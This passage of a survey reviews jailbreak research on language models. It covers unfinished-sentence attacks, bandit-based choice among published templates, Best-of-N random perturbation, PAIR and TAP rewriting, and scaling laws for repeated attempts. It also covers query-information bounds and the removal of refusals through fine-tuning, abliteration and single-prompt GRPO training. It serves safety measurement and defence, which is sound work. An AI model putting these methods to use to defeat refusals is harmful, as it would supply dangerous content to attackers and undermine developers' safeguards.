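A related attack leaves the harmful request as an unfinished sentence, so that the model tends to complete it before it refuses. Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, tested nine kinds of unfinished ending on six open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion weights. On every model, unfinished requests succeeded more often than complete questions, though newer models were more robust. Success varied greatly with the kind of ending, and two of the nine did worse than the complete question, so reporting only the best ending would greatly overstate the attack's reliability. The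 success criterion was also very lenient, since any harmfulness score above zero counted.

### Choosing among published templates

An attacker who finds 70 jailbreak templates online doesn't need to write another, but must find out which ones work on the target. Testing them all on a large set of requests takes many queries. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) used bandit algorithms to reduce the number of queries.

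The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown odds has to divide the plays between trying new machines and returning to the one that has paid best so far. Here each template is a machine, each query is a play, and a harmful answer is a win.

One such algorithm, Thompson sampling, keeps a record of successes and failures for each template. In the usual version, a template with *s* successes and *f* failures has an estimated success rate of

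(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2).

Because each template's success rate is uncertain, the algorithm draws a plausible rate at random for every template before each query, then picks the template with the highest draw. Suppose one template has succeeded in eight of ten attempts and another in one of two. Their estimated rates are 75% and 50%, but the second estimate is much less certain, so the algorithm will still try that template from time to time. A template that has failed in all ten attempts has an estimated rate of 8%, so the algorithm will rarely pick it again.

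Shukla and colleagues used 9,036 harmful requests for learning and a separate 1,239 for the final test. Trying all 70 templates on every learning request would take 632,520 queries per model. The bandit tries one template per request, so it needs 9,036. The researchers tested 15 open-weight models, ranging from 270 million to 120 billion weights.

| Method | Average success rate over the 15 models |
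|---|---|
| The plain request | About 44% |
| One of the strongest templates, used on everything | 73% |
| Five templates per request, chosen by what the algorithm has learned | Up to 97% |

A single template is a compromise because the models have different weaknesses. On OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open model, one of the templates that worked best on other models succeeded only 6% of the time, while Thompson sampling reached 49% with one template per request.

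The headline figure of 97% is an ASR@5, meaning the attacker gets five attempts at each request. Plain requests already succeeded 44% of the time, probably in part because nearly half of them are detailed technical questions that aren't obviously malicious. The jailbreaks therefore added at most 53 points. The researchers set the models to always give the same reply to the same prompt, so sending the plain request five times would not have raised the 44%.

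The judge, a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, was again one of the target models. It classified 94.7% of the replies in a validation set correctly. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it could record about 23% of real failures as successes over five attempts.

The queries used for learning matter most to an attacker with few requests. With 9,036 queries for learning and five per request afterwards, the earlier formula gives about 13 queries per success at a 97% success rate on 1,239 requests. For an attacker with only ten requests, it gives over 900. The algorithms did worse with less practice, and those that see only the result of the template they chose did much worse with none. But an attacker could skip the practice by copying what someone else's algorithm had learned.

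Shukla and colleagues also removed the 60 best templates and ran the attack with the ten worst. Several algorithms still succeeded on about 50% of requests, compared with about 20% for choosing templates at random. They present this as evidence that the method can do well with weak templates. But the plain requests succeeded 44% of the time, so the ten bad templates and a learning algorithm added only about six percentage points. Choosing at random did worse than the plain requests mostly because of templates that made the requests less effective.

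Evidence on closed models is limited. A small test on xAI's Grok used preferences the algorithm had learned on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the success rate was 21%. The success rate varied considerably with the model's settings and the time of day.

### The work behind the prompt

Few studies record how long a successful prompt took to develop. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) did so in *Security Stress Test* for three attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model that refused all their direct requests. They ran the attacks through DeepSeek's own API.

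| Attack | Attacker's time | What the attacker must control | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published jailbreak, reused unchanged | 15 minutes | The user's message | 100% |
| A false claim of special authority | 45 minutes | The user's message and the system prompt | 99.6% |
| A prefilled answer | 150 minutes | The user's message, the system prompt and the start of the answer | 99.6% |

All three count as "one prompt", but developing the prefilled answer took ten times as long as reusing the published jailbreak. The 15 minutes also exclude the time the jailbreak's original author spent on it. All three times are for a skilled team with experience in this kind of work, so a beginner might need longer to write a new prompt, though not to copy an old one.

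Based on the success rates in Timm and colleagues' leaderboard tests, someone combining known techniques at random would have to test an average of about 16 candidates to find one universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and about 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert would need to test one or two for Grok and about two for Gemini. A report that mentioned only the successful prompt would leave out this difference.

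### What happens to a prompt after publication

Developers can respond to a prompt once it is published, but they may not. The published jailbreak in the DeepSeek test had circulated on social media as an attack on an earlier DeepSeek model. In Shukla and colleagues' collection, 16 of the 70 known templates still succeeded on at least 60% of requests, averaged over the 15 models. Some developers may have trained their models against popular templates, which could explain the 6% on OpenAI's open model.

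A developer can easily block an exact text, but an attacker can usually change the wording. Blocking 20 known poems would not stop new ones, and the automatic conversions show that a program can produce thousands. The developer would have to teach the model to recognise harmful requests in verse, and the results with stories suggest that this might not protect it against other literary forms.

Kim, Park and Choi tried a repair of this kind by training a Llama model to refuse as soon as it met a harmful request with one of three kinds of unfinished ending. The improvement was uneven even across those three. With one exception, the model's resistance to the six other kinds hardly changed or got worse. The same training made a small Qwen model produce harmful answers more often. The researchers suggest that the models had learned to spot particular phrases but not to recognise that they were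 continuing something harmful.

Anthropic removed prefilling from its API, which blocks every prefilled text there, whatever its wording. This doesn't stop jailbreaks contained entirely in the user's message, such as the poems, the stories and the published DeepSeek jailbreak. DeepSeek could still block that jailbreak on its own servers, but it can't change copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

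## Repeated attempts and how success grows with queries

A harmful request that a model has refused 99 times may succeed on the hundredth attempt. ASR@N measures the effect of retrying as the share of requests that succeed at least once in N attempts.

### From one attempt to many

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt at a request succeeds. If attempts are independent, all *N* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which *p* is 1% for every attempt. The chance that at least one of 90 attempts succeeds is then about 60%.

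Some requests are much harder than others, so each has its own *p*. Averaging over all the requests in a test gives

ASR@*N* = 1 − average of (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Putting the average *p* into the formula for a single request usually gives a much higher answer. In an invented example, *p* is 1% for half the requests and 0.01% for the other half.

| Attempts per request | ASR@N for the mixed requests | ASR@N if every request had the average *p* |
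|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 32% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 82% | almost 100% |

A test with one attempt per request doesn't distinguish these two sets. After 1,000 attempts, almost every easy request has succeeded but only about 10% of the hard ones have. Nearly all further successes must come from the hard requests, which take 10,000 attempts each on average. At large *N*, the curve therefore depends on how many requests have a *p* close to zero. If some have a *p* of exactly zero, the curve levels off below 100%.

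The same gap appears in real data. Zhang and colleagues tried each of 100 requests 100 times on models with no added defence, randomly altering the characters each time. On Gemma 2, 4.3% of attempts succeeded. If every request had had that chance of success on each attempt, about 99% of requests would have succeeded at least once, but only 62% did. By the same calculation, nearly 100% of requests should have succeeded at least once on Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, but the actual figures were 89% and 92%.

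Researchers don't need a separate experiment for each value of *N*. If *k* of *M* saved attempts at a request succeeded, the chance that a random *N* of them include a success is

1 − C(*M* − *k*, *N*) / C(*M*, *N*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With two successes in 100 saved attempts, for example, ten attempts would include at least one success 19% of the time. The saved attempts must genuinely differ for this to describe an attacker's chances.

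The formula only works up to the number of saved attempts, and requests that never succeeded are the main difficulty. A request that has failed 100 times in a row may have a *p* of zero, but a *p* of almost 3% would also produce 100 straight failures about 5% of the time.

A single refusal can reveal very little about whether repeated attempts will succeed. When Nguyen and colleagues tested 50 plain requests on Llama 2, none succeeded at the first attempt, but half did within 100 attempts. Suppose every request had a 0.7% chance of success per attempt, which gives about an even chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. A test that sent each of the 50 requests once would still find no successes about 71% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful answers less likely without ruling them out, but they leave open how many of the extra successes were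 incoherent replies that the judge wrongly counted as successes.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) attacked the leading models of the time through repeated attempts. Their program randomly changes a request while keeping it readable, for example by scrambling letters or adding odd capitals, and sends it to the model. It repeats this with new changes until a judge finds a harmful reply or the budget runs out. The program needs access only to the model's replies, and it doesn't use the result of one attempt to choose the next set of changes.

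"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" tested 159 HarmBench requests with up to 10,000 attempts at each, and checked every apparent success by hand. A reply counted if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete. The attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o, 78% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% to Gemini 1.5 Pro. A single attempt with the unmodified request succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude and never on Gemini.

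On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate had already reached 41% after 100 attempts. The first 100 attempts produced 53–71% of all the jailbreaks on the Claude and GPT models, compared with 22–30% on the Gemini models. The method also worked when the request was presented as an image of text or as speech, with the program varying features such as the font or pitch. With up to 7,200 attempts, it succeeded on 25–88% of image requests and 59–87% of spoken requests, depending on the model.

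With 500 attempts each, randomly altered text requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as repeated, unaltered ones on the three models compared. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's replies, lowered their success rate by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points. On some models, then, varying the request made up for almost all of the lost variation in the replies.

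Successful prompts often failed when reused. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts again, 100 times each, they got harmful replies on average 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for speech. The original successes therefore depended partly on chance. But 30% is still far higher than the success rate of a typical attempt at a request that took hundreds of tries, so the search was also finding unusually effective versions of the request. If every successful text prompt had a 30% chance of working again, an attacker who sent one three more times would have about a 66% chance of getting at least one more harmful answer, though the real chances varied widely between prompts.

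The requests that needed the most attempts on one model also tended to need the most on others. For most pairs of models, the correlation between their rankings of requests by attempts needed was between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 means an identical order. It was only 0.3–0.5 for pairs that included the model with Circuit Breakers. The hard requests that lower ASR@N at large *N* therefore seem to be hard partly because of what they ask for.

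Raising *p* can save thousands of attempts. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Hughes and colleagues combined Best-of-N with many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. The examples alone succeeded only 6.3% of the time, but adding them to Best-of-N cut the attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274.

### Learning from each refusal

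Best-of-N discards every failed attempt, whereas PAIR has a second language model use the refusals to decide how to rewrite the request. Chao and colleagues described PAIR in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023).

Because each rewrite depends on earlier replies, the attempts aren't independent. If the chance of success in round *i*, after failures in all the earlier rounds, is *p*ᵢ, the whole search fails with probability

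(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

Rewriting helps if it makes the later chances higher than they would have been for another random variation.

Researchers choose how many searches PAIR runs and how long each may last, so its query count is not fixed at twenty. Nguyen and colleagues allowed at most nine queries to the target per request. Franco (2026), *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, allowed up to 96 in tests of three Anthropic models. This study also used the five-judge panel described in the previous section.

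| Target | Most queries per request | PAIR's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | 9 | 8% |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 9 | 20% |
| Vicuna (7 billion) | 9 | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96 | 7.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96 | 4.7% |

The two studies used different requests and judges, so the table doesn't measure how much robustness has improved. The attack failed on most requests to all five models, so twenty queries is not the typical number needed for every model. On Vicuna, 24% of plain requests succeeded on the first attempt, so PAIR added at most ten percentage points.

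The rates for the Claude models may understate how often an attack can succeed within 96 queries. Each search stopped as soon as a fast automatic scorer marked a reply as a success, but the panel later confirmed only 15.5% of those successes for Opus 4.8. Many searches therefore ended on a reply that the panel rejected, possibly with most of their queries unused. The test of Fable 5 also covered only 27 of the study's 55 subcategories of harm.

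Franco tested the newer Fable 5.1 with TAP, the tree-based rewriting attack, and with a persuasion attack that makes one attempt and gets no feedback. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much a search helps.

| Model | Persuasion, one attempt | TAP, up to three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| Fable 5 | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| Fable 5.1 | 7.6% | 8.8% |

The search added about five points on the two older models but only one on Fable 5.1. The comparison is imperfect because TAP does more than repeat the persuasion attack, and because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1.

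About half of TAP's successes against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came in the first of its three rounds. Franco reads this as a sign of diminishing returns from longer searches. But the easiest requests always succeed first, even when an attacker repeats attempts blindly, so early successes are also compatible with slow gains over thousands of attempts, and the older Best-of-N results show both patterns. A test with at most 96 queries per request can't show how these models would withstand 10,000.

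### The dispute over the shape of the curve

Testers can often afford a hundred attempts per request, while an attacker with an open-weight model might make many thousands. Researchers have therefore tried to predict success at large *N* from smaller tests. Hughes and colleagues fitted their results with a power law,

−log(ASR@*N*) = *aN*^(−*b*),

in which *a* and *b* are constants for each model. When the success rate is near 100%, the left side is almost equal to the share of requests that still fail. The formula then means that each tenfold increase in attempts divides the failures by the same factor. A curve through the two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000, has a *b* of about 0.28. Continued to 100,000 attempts, it would reach about 88%.

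The power law, fitted to only the first 1,000 attempts, predicted the success rate on text at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for models on which the attack ended with a high success rate. The fit also didn't explain why the curve has this shape.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derived a power law from an assumption about the requests. They assume that the values of *p* follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two adjustable constants, α and β. After *N* attempts, most of the surviving requests have a *p* below roughly 1/*N*. In a Beta distribution, the share of requests that close to zero is proportional to *N*^(−α), which gives

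ASR@*N* ≈ 1 − *cN*^(−α),

where *c* depends on α and β.

Feng and colleagues predict the failure rate by estimating α from the number of successes on each request, then scaling down the failure rate already observed. If α is 0.4, a tenfold increase in attempts divides the failure rate by 10^0.4, or about 2.5. If 27% of requests still fail after 100 attempts, about 11% should fail after 1,000 and 4% after 10,000.

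They tested this on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two judges and two models, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. From 100 attempts per request, the Beta method predicted ASR@1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Its largest error was six points, for random text changes on GPT-4.1-mini. A simpler method, which uses each request's observed success rate as its *p*, had an average error of 12.04 points. It underestimates later success because it treats a request as impossible to jailbreak if all 100 attempts failed.

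Here too, the ranking of attacks depended on the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes did worse than a trained suffix generator on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong attack can change the type of curve. Their explanation concerns the safest requests. If some requests have a *p* as close to zero as one likes, repeated sampling produces a power law. If every request has at least some minimum chance of success, failures eventually fall exponentially:

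share still failing ≈ *CN*^(−ν)e^(−μ*N*),

where *C* and ν are constants and μ reflects the minimum chance. When μ is zero, only the power law remains. When μ is 0.001, the exponential part alone reduces the failures by 63% over 1,000 attempts and by more than 99.99% over 10,000.

In the experiments, plain requests followed the power law. Growth was faster when the request included a suffix from GCG or a prompt from AutoDAN, an attack that uses genetic search. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* reports broadly similar trends for models with 3 to 70 billion weights and for requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. Not every model changed in this way, however. A small Llama 3.2 model moved away from the power law under attack, while a stronger model, which the paper calls GPT-Turbo-4.5, roughly kept to it.

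To explain the difference, the researchers built a mathematical model based on the physics of spin glasses, which are disordered magnetic materials with many possible stable states. In the model, some groups of states represent unsafe answers, and an attack acts like a magnetic field that pulls the system towards them. A weak field leaves some requests almost perfectly safe, while a strong one gives every request some chance of an unsafe answer. The model shows that this mechanism could produce both curves, but it doesn't show that language models work this way.

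*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, September 2026) disputes both the fixed power law and the evidence for exponential growth. In its model, refusal is a barrier, and the chance of a harmful reply falls exponentially with the barrier's height. Part of the height depends on the request, and part varies randomly with each alteration. Five numbers describe a language model: the average and spread of each part, and the correlation between the two.

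In the barrier model with one reply per alteration, the logarithm of *p* follows roughly a bell curve across requests. This distribution has fewer requests extremely close to *p* = 0 than a Beta distribution does, so the exponent of the power law slowly increases with *N*. In Biroli's measurements, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Making ten times as many attempts would reduce the failures by about a fifth at an exponent of 0.1 and by 99% at an exponent of 2.

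Biroli fitted the statistical model to results from up to 100 alterations of each of 400 AdvBench requests, then ran 10,000 new alterations per request on two Qwen models. The predicted share of surviving requests was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.7 on the smaller Qwen model and 1.9 on the larger for Feng and colleagues' Beta distribution. On the smaller model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. This agrees with Feng and colleagues' good results at 1,000 attempts, since small differences in the distribution matter more as *N* grows.

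Biroli argues that the apparent exponential growth can come from testing a limited number of requests. Once every request but the hardest has succeeded, the average depends on that request alone, and the chance that it is still failing falls exponentially with further attempts. Similarly, in the invented example above, only the requests with a *p* of 0.01% are left after 10,000 attempts, and another 10,000 attempts reduce the failures from 18% to 7%. In Biroli's data, larger random subsets of the 400 requests followed the slower curve for longer, which wouldn't be expected if exponential growth were a real property of the model.

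| Study | Assumption about *p* | Main evidence | Range of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Beta distribution across requests | 159 requests, two models, three attacks | From 100 attempts to 1,000 |
| Halder and colleagues | A strong attack gives every request a minimum *p* | Llama and OLMo models, with and without optimised attacks | A formula for very large *N* |
| Biroli | The logarithm of *p* follows roughly a bell curve | 400 requests, five open-weight models | From 100 attempts to 10,000 on two models |

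Biroli has the best evidence on whether the exponent is constant, because the prediction covers a hundredfold increase in attempts and the study tests the Beta distribution directly. The evidence on exponential growth is less conclusive. Biroli altered requests with random noise, mostly by changing the embeddings of open-weight models, and says the framework doesn't cover iterative attacks such as GCG. Halder and colleagues saw this exponential growth after adding prompts from GCG and AutoDAN. A direct test would repeat their experiment with many more requests and check whether the exponential part starts later.

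Errors by automated judges also complicate the dispute. A judge that wrongly accepts even a small, constant share of replies gives every request a minimum *p*, which alone can create exponential growth. In a human audit, only 14% of the replies accepted by Biroli's main judge were harmful. Biroli repeated the analysis with HarmBench's judge, for which 79% of accepted replies were harmful, and the predictions were still accurate. But the smaller Qwen model then seemed much harder to jailbreak. The number of attempts at which its hardest request would dominate rose from about 100 to an estimated 20,000.

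The choice of curve matters most for estimating rare attack failures. Suppose 20% of requests still fail after 100 attempts. Reducing that to 0.1% would take about 57 million attempts per request if the exponent stayed at 0.4, but about 1,400 if it were 2. In all three accounts, the success rate after one attempt can greatly understate the rate after 1,000.

The barrier model also implies that, of two language models with the same typical barrier, the one whose barriers vary more across requests is easier to jailbreak with a few attempts but harder to jailbreak on every request with many. A developer concerned about casual misuse would want to raise the lowest barriers. A developer concerned about persistent attackers would care most about the barriers around the most dangerous requests, but ASR@N gives every request the same weight.

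### How much information each reply gives away

The curves above describe attackers who repeat their attempts without learning from the replies. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) ask how many queries the best possible attacker would need, given what each reply reveals. They treat an attack as a search for a hidden fact, such as whether a given approach will get past the model's refusals.

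Let *I* be the average amount of information that one reply provides about this fact, measured in bits. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the attacker accepts a probability ε of failing, Kaneko and Baldwin's lower bound on the number of queries is

*N* ≥ log₂(1/ε) / *I*.

For a 1% chance of failure, log₂(1/ε) is about 6.6, so the attacker needs at least 664 queries if each reply reveals 0.01 bits, or 67 if it reveals 0.1. Reducing the chance of failure to 0.01% only doubles the minimum at 0.01 bits per reply, to 1,329.

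Kaneko and Baldwin estimate that an attack needs roughly 1/ε queries when replies reveal almost nothing. Cutting the chance of failure from 1% to 0.01% would then take a hundred times as many queries instead of twice as many. Because 1/ε describes only the rate of growth and leaves out constants, 100 queries at ε = 1% is not directly comparable with the 664 above. Feng and colleagues' power law grows at the same rate when α is 1, if ε is the share of requests that still fail.

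The bound works best when each reply reveals little information. If a single reply settled a yes-or-no question, *I* would be one bit and one query would be enough, but the formula would give seven for a 1% chance of failure. The useful prediction is that doubling the information per reply halves the number of queries.

Kaneko and Baldwin tested that relationship on seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. Besides jailbreaks, they tested attempts to extract a hidden system prompt and to recover text that a model had been trained to forget. They varied whether the attacker saw only the answer or also the token probabilities, the model's written reasoning, or both. They set a limit of 2,000 queries.

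Attacks took about 1,000 queries when the attacker could see only the model's answer, about 100 when it could see token probabilities, and a few dozen when it could see the reasoning. For PAIR and GCG, which adapt to what they observe, a line fitted to the logarithms of information and queries had an average slope between −0.97 and −1.03 on each model, close to the predicted −1. For attacks that only paraphrased the request, the slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, which is consistent with these attacks using little of the available information.

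The close match is not so surprising for jailbreaks, because the visible answer largely determines whether the attack succeeded. When a model rarely complies, its answers tend to carry little information about success on average, and attacks tend to need many queries. Kaneko and Baldwin also estimated *I* with a trained neural network, and they counted a jailbreak whenever OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the reply, whether or not the reply was useful. The large differences between the kinds of access are more useful in practice, though they may not be the same for other models and attacks.

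*How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), from the researchers' university, MBZUAI, suggests using the bound to set query limits. If a provider allows *N* queries an hour and each reveals *I* bits, the attacker gains at most *N* × *I* bits an hour. A provider that wants to show more of a model's reasoning could therefore lower the query limit to compensate. The article also warns that response times and stored results can leak information that the calculation leaves out, and that a weak filter leaves the provider exposed even if an attack needs many queries in theory. Hiding the reasoning and the token probabilities would do little against Best-of-N, which relies only on whether a reply is harmful. A query limit would slow down both Best-of-N and attacks that use the extra information.

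## One training example and the loss of refusal

A little further training can remove most of a model's refusals, so that ordinary queries are enough to get harmful answers. Researchers first did this with about a hundred harmful examples, then with ten, and most recently with a single prompt and no answer.

### A hundred examples, then ten

Two papers from October 2023 showed that a little training can remove a model's safeguards. *Shadow Alignment* (2023) trained eight open-weight chat models from five organisations on 100 harmful examples. Each pass through the examples produced one weight update, and the attack took 25 updates for the smaller models and 15 for the larger ones. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the models lost their safeguards but kept their other abilities.

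In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained models on smaller sets of harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They made five passes over each set, then tested the models on 330 other harmful requests. GPT-4 scored each reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success.

| Harmful training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 (7 billion weights) |
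|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and adding more examples made little difference. Llama 2 needed more training. The rise from 50% to 80% in the table could be due to more examples or more weight updates, because going from ten examples to 50 also increased the number of updates from five to 25.

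Qi and colleagues also removed refusals without putting any harmful text in the training data. They wrote ten examples in which the model takes on an obedient character and agrees to harmless requests. The attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo was 0% before training, 7.3% after three passes through the examples, and 87.3% after ten. During the tests, the system prompt gave the model the same character, and each request opened with a matching phrase. The original model refused every request under that system prompt, so the training mattered, but the attack combined fine-tuning with a jailbreak prompt.

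### Success after each update

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained the same Llama 2 model on the 100 harmful examples from the 2023 paper and measured the attack's success rate during training. It rose from 1.5% at the start to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. A single update would probably have achieved less than 22%, so this result is not evidence that one step is enough.

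These updates were also large, each using up to 64 examples. If an example averages 500 tokens, the approximation from the section on units gives about 8,000 TFLOPs for all six, more than three times the computation of a hundred updates on one example each. A data-centre chip running at its peak speed could still do all six in about eight seconds.

### Reward training on one mild prompt

In these attacks, the researchers had to supply answers as well as requests. GRP-Obliteration, which Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft published in February 2026, needs only requests. In its smallest form, it uses a single prompt asking for an alarming fake news article. Microsoft notes that the prompt is relatively mild and doesn't mention violence, illegal activity or explicit content.

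The method turns a common training technique, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), against its usual purpose. Developers use GRPO to make models more helpful and better behaved. Here it works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the prompt.
2. A judge model gives the highest scores to answers that do what the prompt asks, are harmful and go into detail.
3. The training program compares each answer's score with the average for the group.
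4. A weight update makes the above-average answers more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model helps to preserve its other abilities.

If an answer scores *r* in a group with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the comparison in the third step is

*A* = (*r* − μ) / σ.

In an invented example, seven of eight answers are refusals that score 0.1, and the eighth is a half-hearted attempt that scores 0.5. The mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation about 0.13, so the eighth answer gets an *A* of about 2.6. It becomes more likely because the judge scored it higher than the others. As attempts like this become common, the average rises and an answer has to comply more fully to score above it.

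If all eight answers had scored the same, the model would have learned nothing from the round. This may partly explain why a mild prompt works. Before this training, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B already complied with 20% of the fake-news requests in SORRY-Bench, so some of its early answers to the training prompt probably scored higher than others.

Russinovich and colleagues tested 15 models with 7 to 20 billion weights. They used the five public sets of harmful requests described earlier and six tests of general ability, including knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. They combined the results in an overall score:

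overall score = attack success rate × share of ability retained.

A model that answers 90% of harmful requests but keeps only 80% of its ability would score 72%. The formula therefore penalises attacks that stop refusals by damaging the model. The table gives the averages, and its first row was calculated from the paper's results for the unmodified models.

| Method | Average overall score |
|---|---|
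| No attack | about 22% |
| GRP-Obliteration with a full set of prompts | 81% |
| GRP-Obliteration with one prompt | 79% |
| Abliteration, which edits out a "refusal direction" in the model's activity | 69% |
| TwinBreak, which removes weights that seem to be related to safety | 58% |

One prompt did almost as well as the full set. Its ten-point lead over abliteration is less convincing. The researchers tested abliteration on edited models that other people had published, and some of these were badly damaged. Two edited versions of Ministral, a Mistral AI model, scored about 25% on a multiple-choice knowledge test, which is no better than guessing. Recalculating the paper's results without the four Ministral models gives both methods about 80%. Abliteration also did better on five individual models, including all four ordinary Qwen models. The TwinBreak average covers only ten models because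 its published code didn't support the others.

On GPT-OSS-20B, training on the one prompt raised the success rate on SORRY-Bench from 13% to 93%. The increase extended well beyond fake news, with success on malware requests rising from 0% to 90% and reaching at least 60% in each of the 44 categories. The score on StrongREJECT reached only 46%. The two benchmarks contain different requests, but StrongREJECT also measures how useful the answers are, so the gap suggests many answers were compliant but poor. The other models show the same pattern, and the average across all 15 after training on one prompt was about 92% on SORRY-Bench and 59% on StrongREJECT.

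Most models kept nearly all of their ability, but Qwen3 with 14 billion weights fell from 92% to 71% on a mathematics test, and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek's output fell from 59% to 25% on an instruction-following test.

### What "one prompt" leaves out

GRP-Obliteration typically takes one to ten passes through the single prompt, and the model writes eight answers on each pass. Ten passes therefore need at least 80 answers and 80 verdicts from the judge. The researchers also copied the prompt across several processors, so the real numbers were probably higher. They report passes rather than weight updates, so their count isn't directly comparable with the six updates on Llama 2.

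The attack also depends on a strong judge, GPT-4.1, whose scores supply much of the information about what counts as a harmful answer. In the 2023 attacks, that information came from the example answers. The researchers also tuned the training for each family of models and used the judge's scores to decide when to stop each run. The main results come from one prompt, so they don't show whether any mild prompt would work.

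A judge can also give high scores to wrong answers. *Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a defence that trains a model to give convincing but wrong answers once someone has removed its refusals. GRP-Obliteration removed the refusals from a defended version of Qwen3, and the most heavily trained version earned a high score from the judge, which scored compliance and detail without checking whether the answers were correct. More than half of that version's answers contained fatal flaws, compared with 7–8% for undefended models after the same attack. The low figure for undefended models suggests that the attack normally leaves a model's knowledge usable.

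Other kinds of training can do more damage. Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, compared two ways of unaligning six models: fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, 100 of them harmful, and editing the weights to remove the refusal direction. Each method reduced refusals more on three of the models. But fine-tuning lowered scores on general tests by an average of 13.4%, compared with 2.2% for editing. Three of the six fine-tuned models were less helpful with cyberattacks than the originals, even though they refused less.

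Some of that damage may come from the other 4,900 examples, which were mostly text from books, and from five passes through the whole set, so a few updates on harmful examples alone might do less damage. The result still shows that counting refusals can overstate what an attacker gains.

### Losing refusals by accident

Companies often fine-tune a chat model on ordinary examples to suit their products, and this can also weaken its refusals unintentionally. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo for a single pass on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers. The success rate of plain harmful requests rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. On Llama 2 it rose from 0.3% to 16.1%.

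More recent studies have found much larger effects with far less data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 on 100 random Alpaca examples for five passes, or 25 updates, and the success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. They also gave two copies of the model extra safety training first, one with 256 examples and the other with about 10,000. Both copies refused every test request after this safety training, but training on the same 100 harmless examples raised their success rates to 85.7% and 59.6%, respectively.

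The result depends heavily on how the training changes the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small number of additional ones. With LoRA, 100 examples left Llama 3.1 at 2.4%, and it took 5,000 to reach 44.8%. Training all the weights on 100 examples also cut the model's score on a knowledge test from 69% to 55%. A company would probably notice a drop that large, so accidents this severe may be less common in practice than the 75.4% suggests.

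The kind of fine-tuning data also matters. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights on harmless data, producing 138 fine-tuned versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least ten percentage points. The table covers the LoRA fine-tunes of seven of the models and excludes the eighth, which uses only some of its weights for each token. They trained each model three times on every dataset, with different random seeds.

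| Harmless data | Fine-tunes that weakened refusal | Median rise in compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) | 15 of 21 | 15 points |

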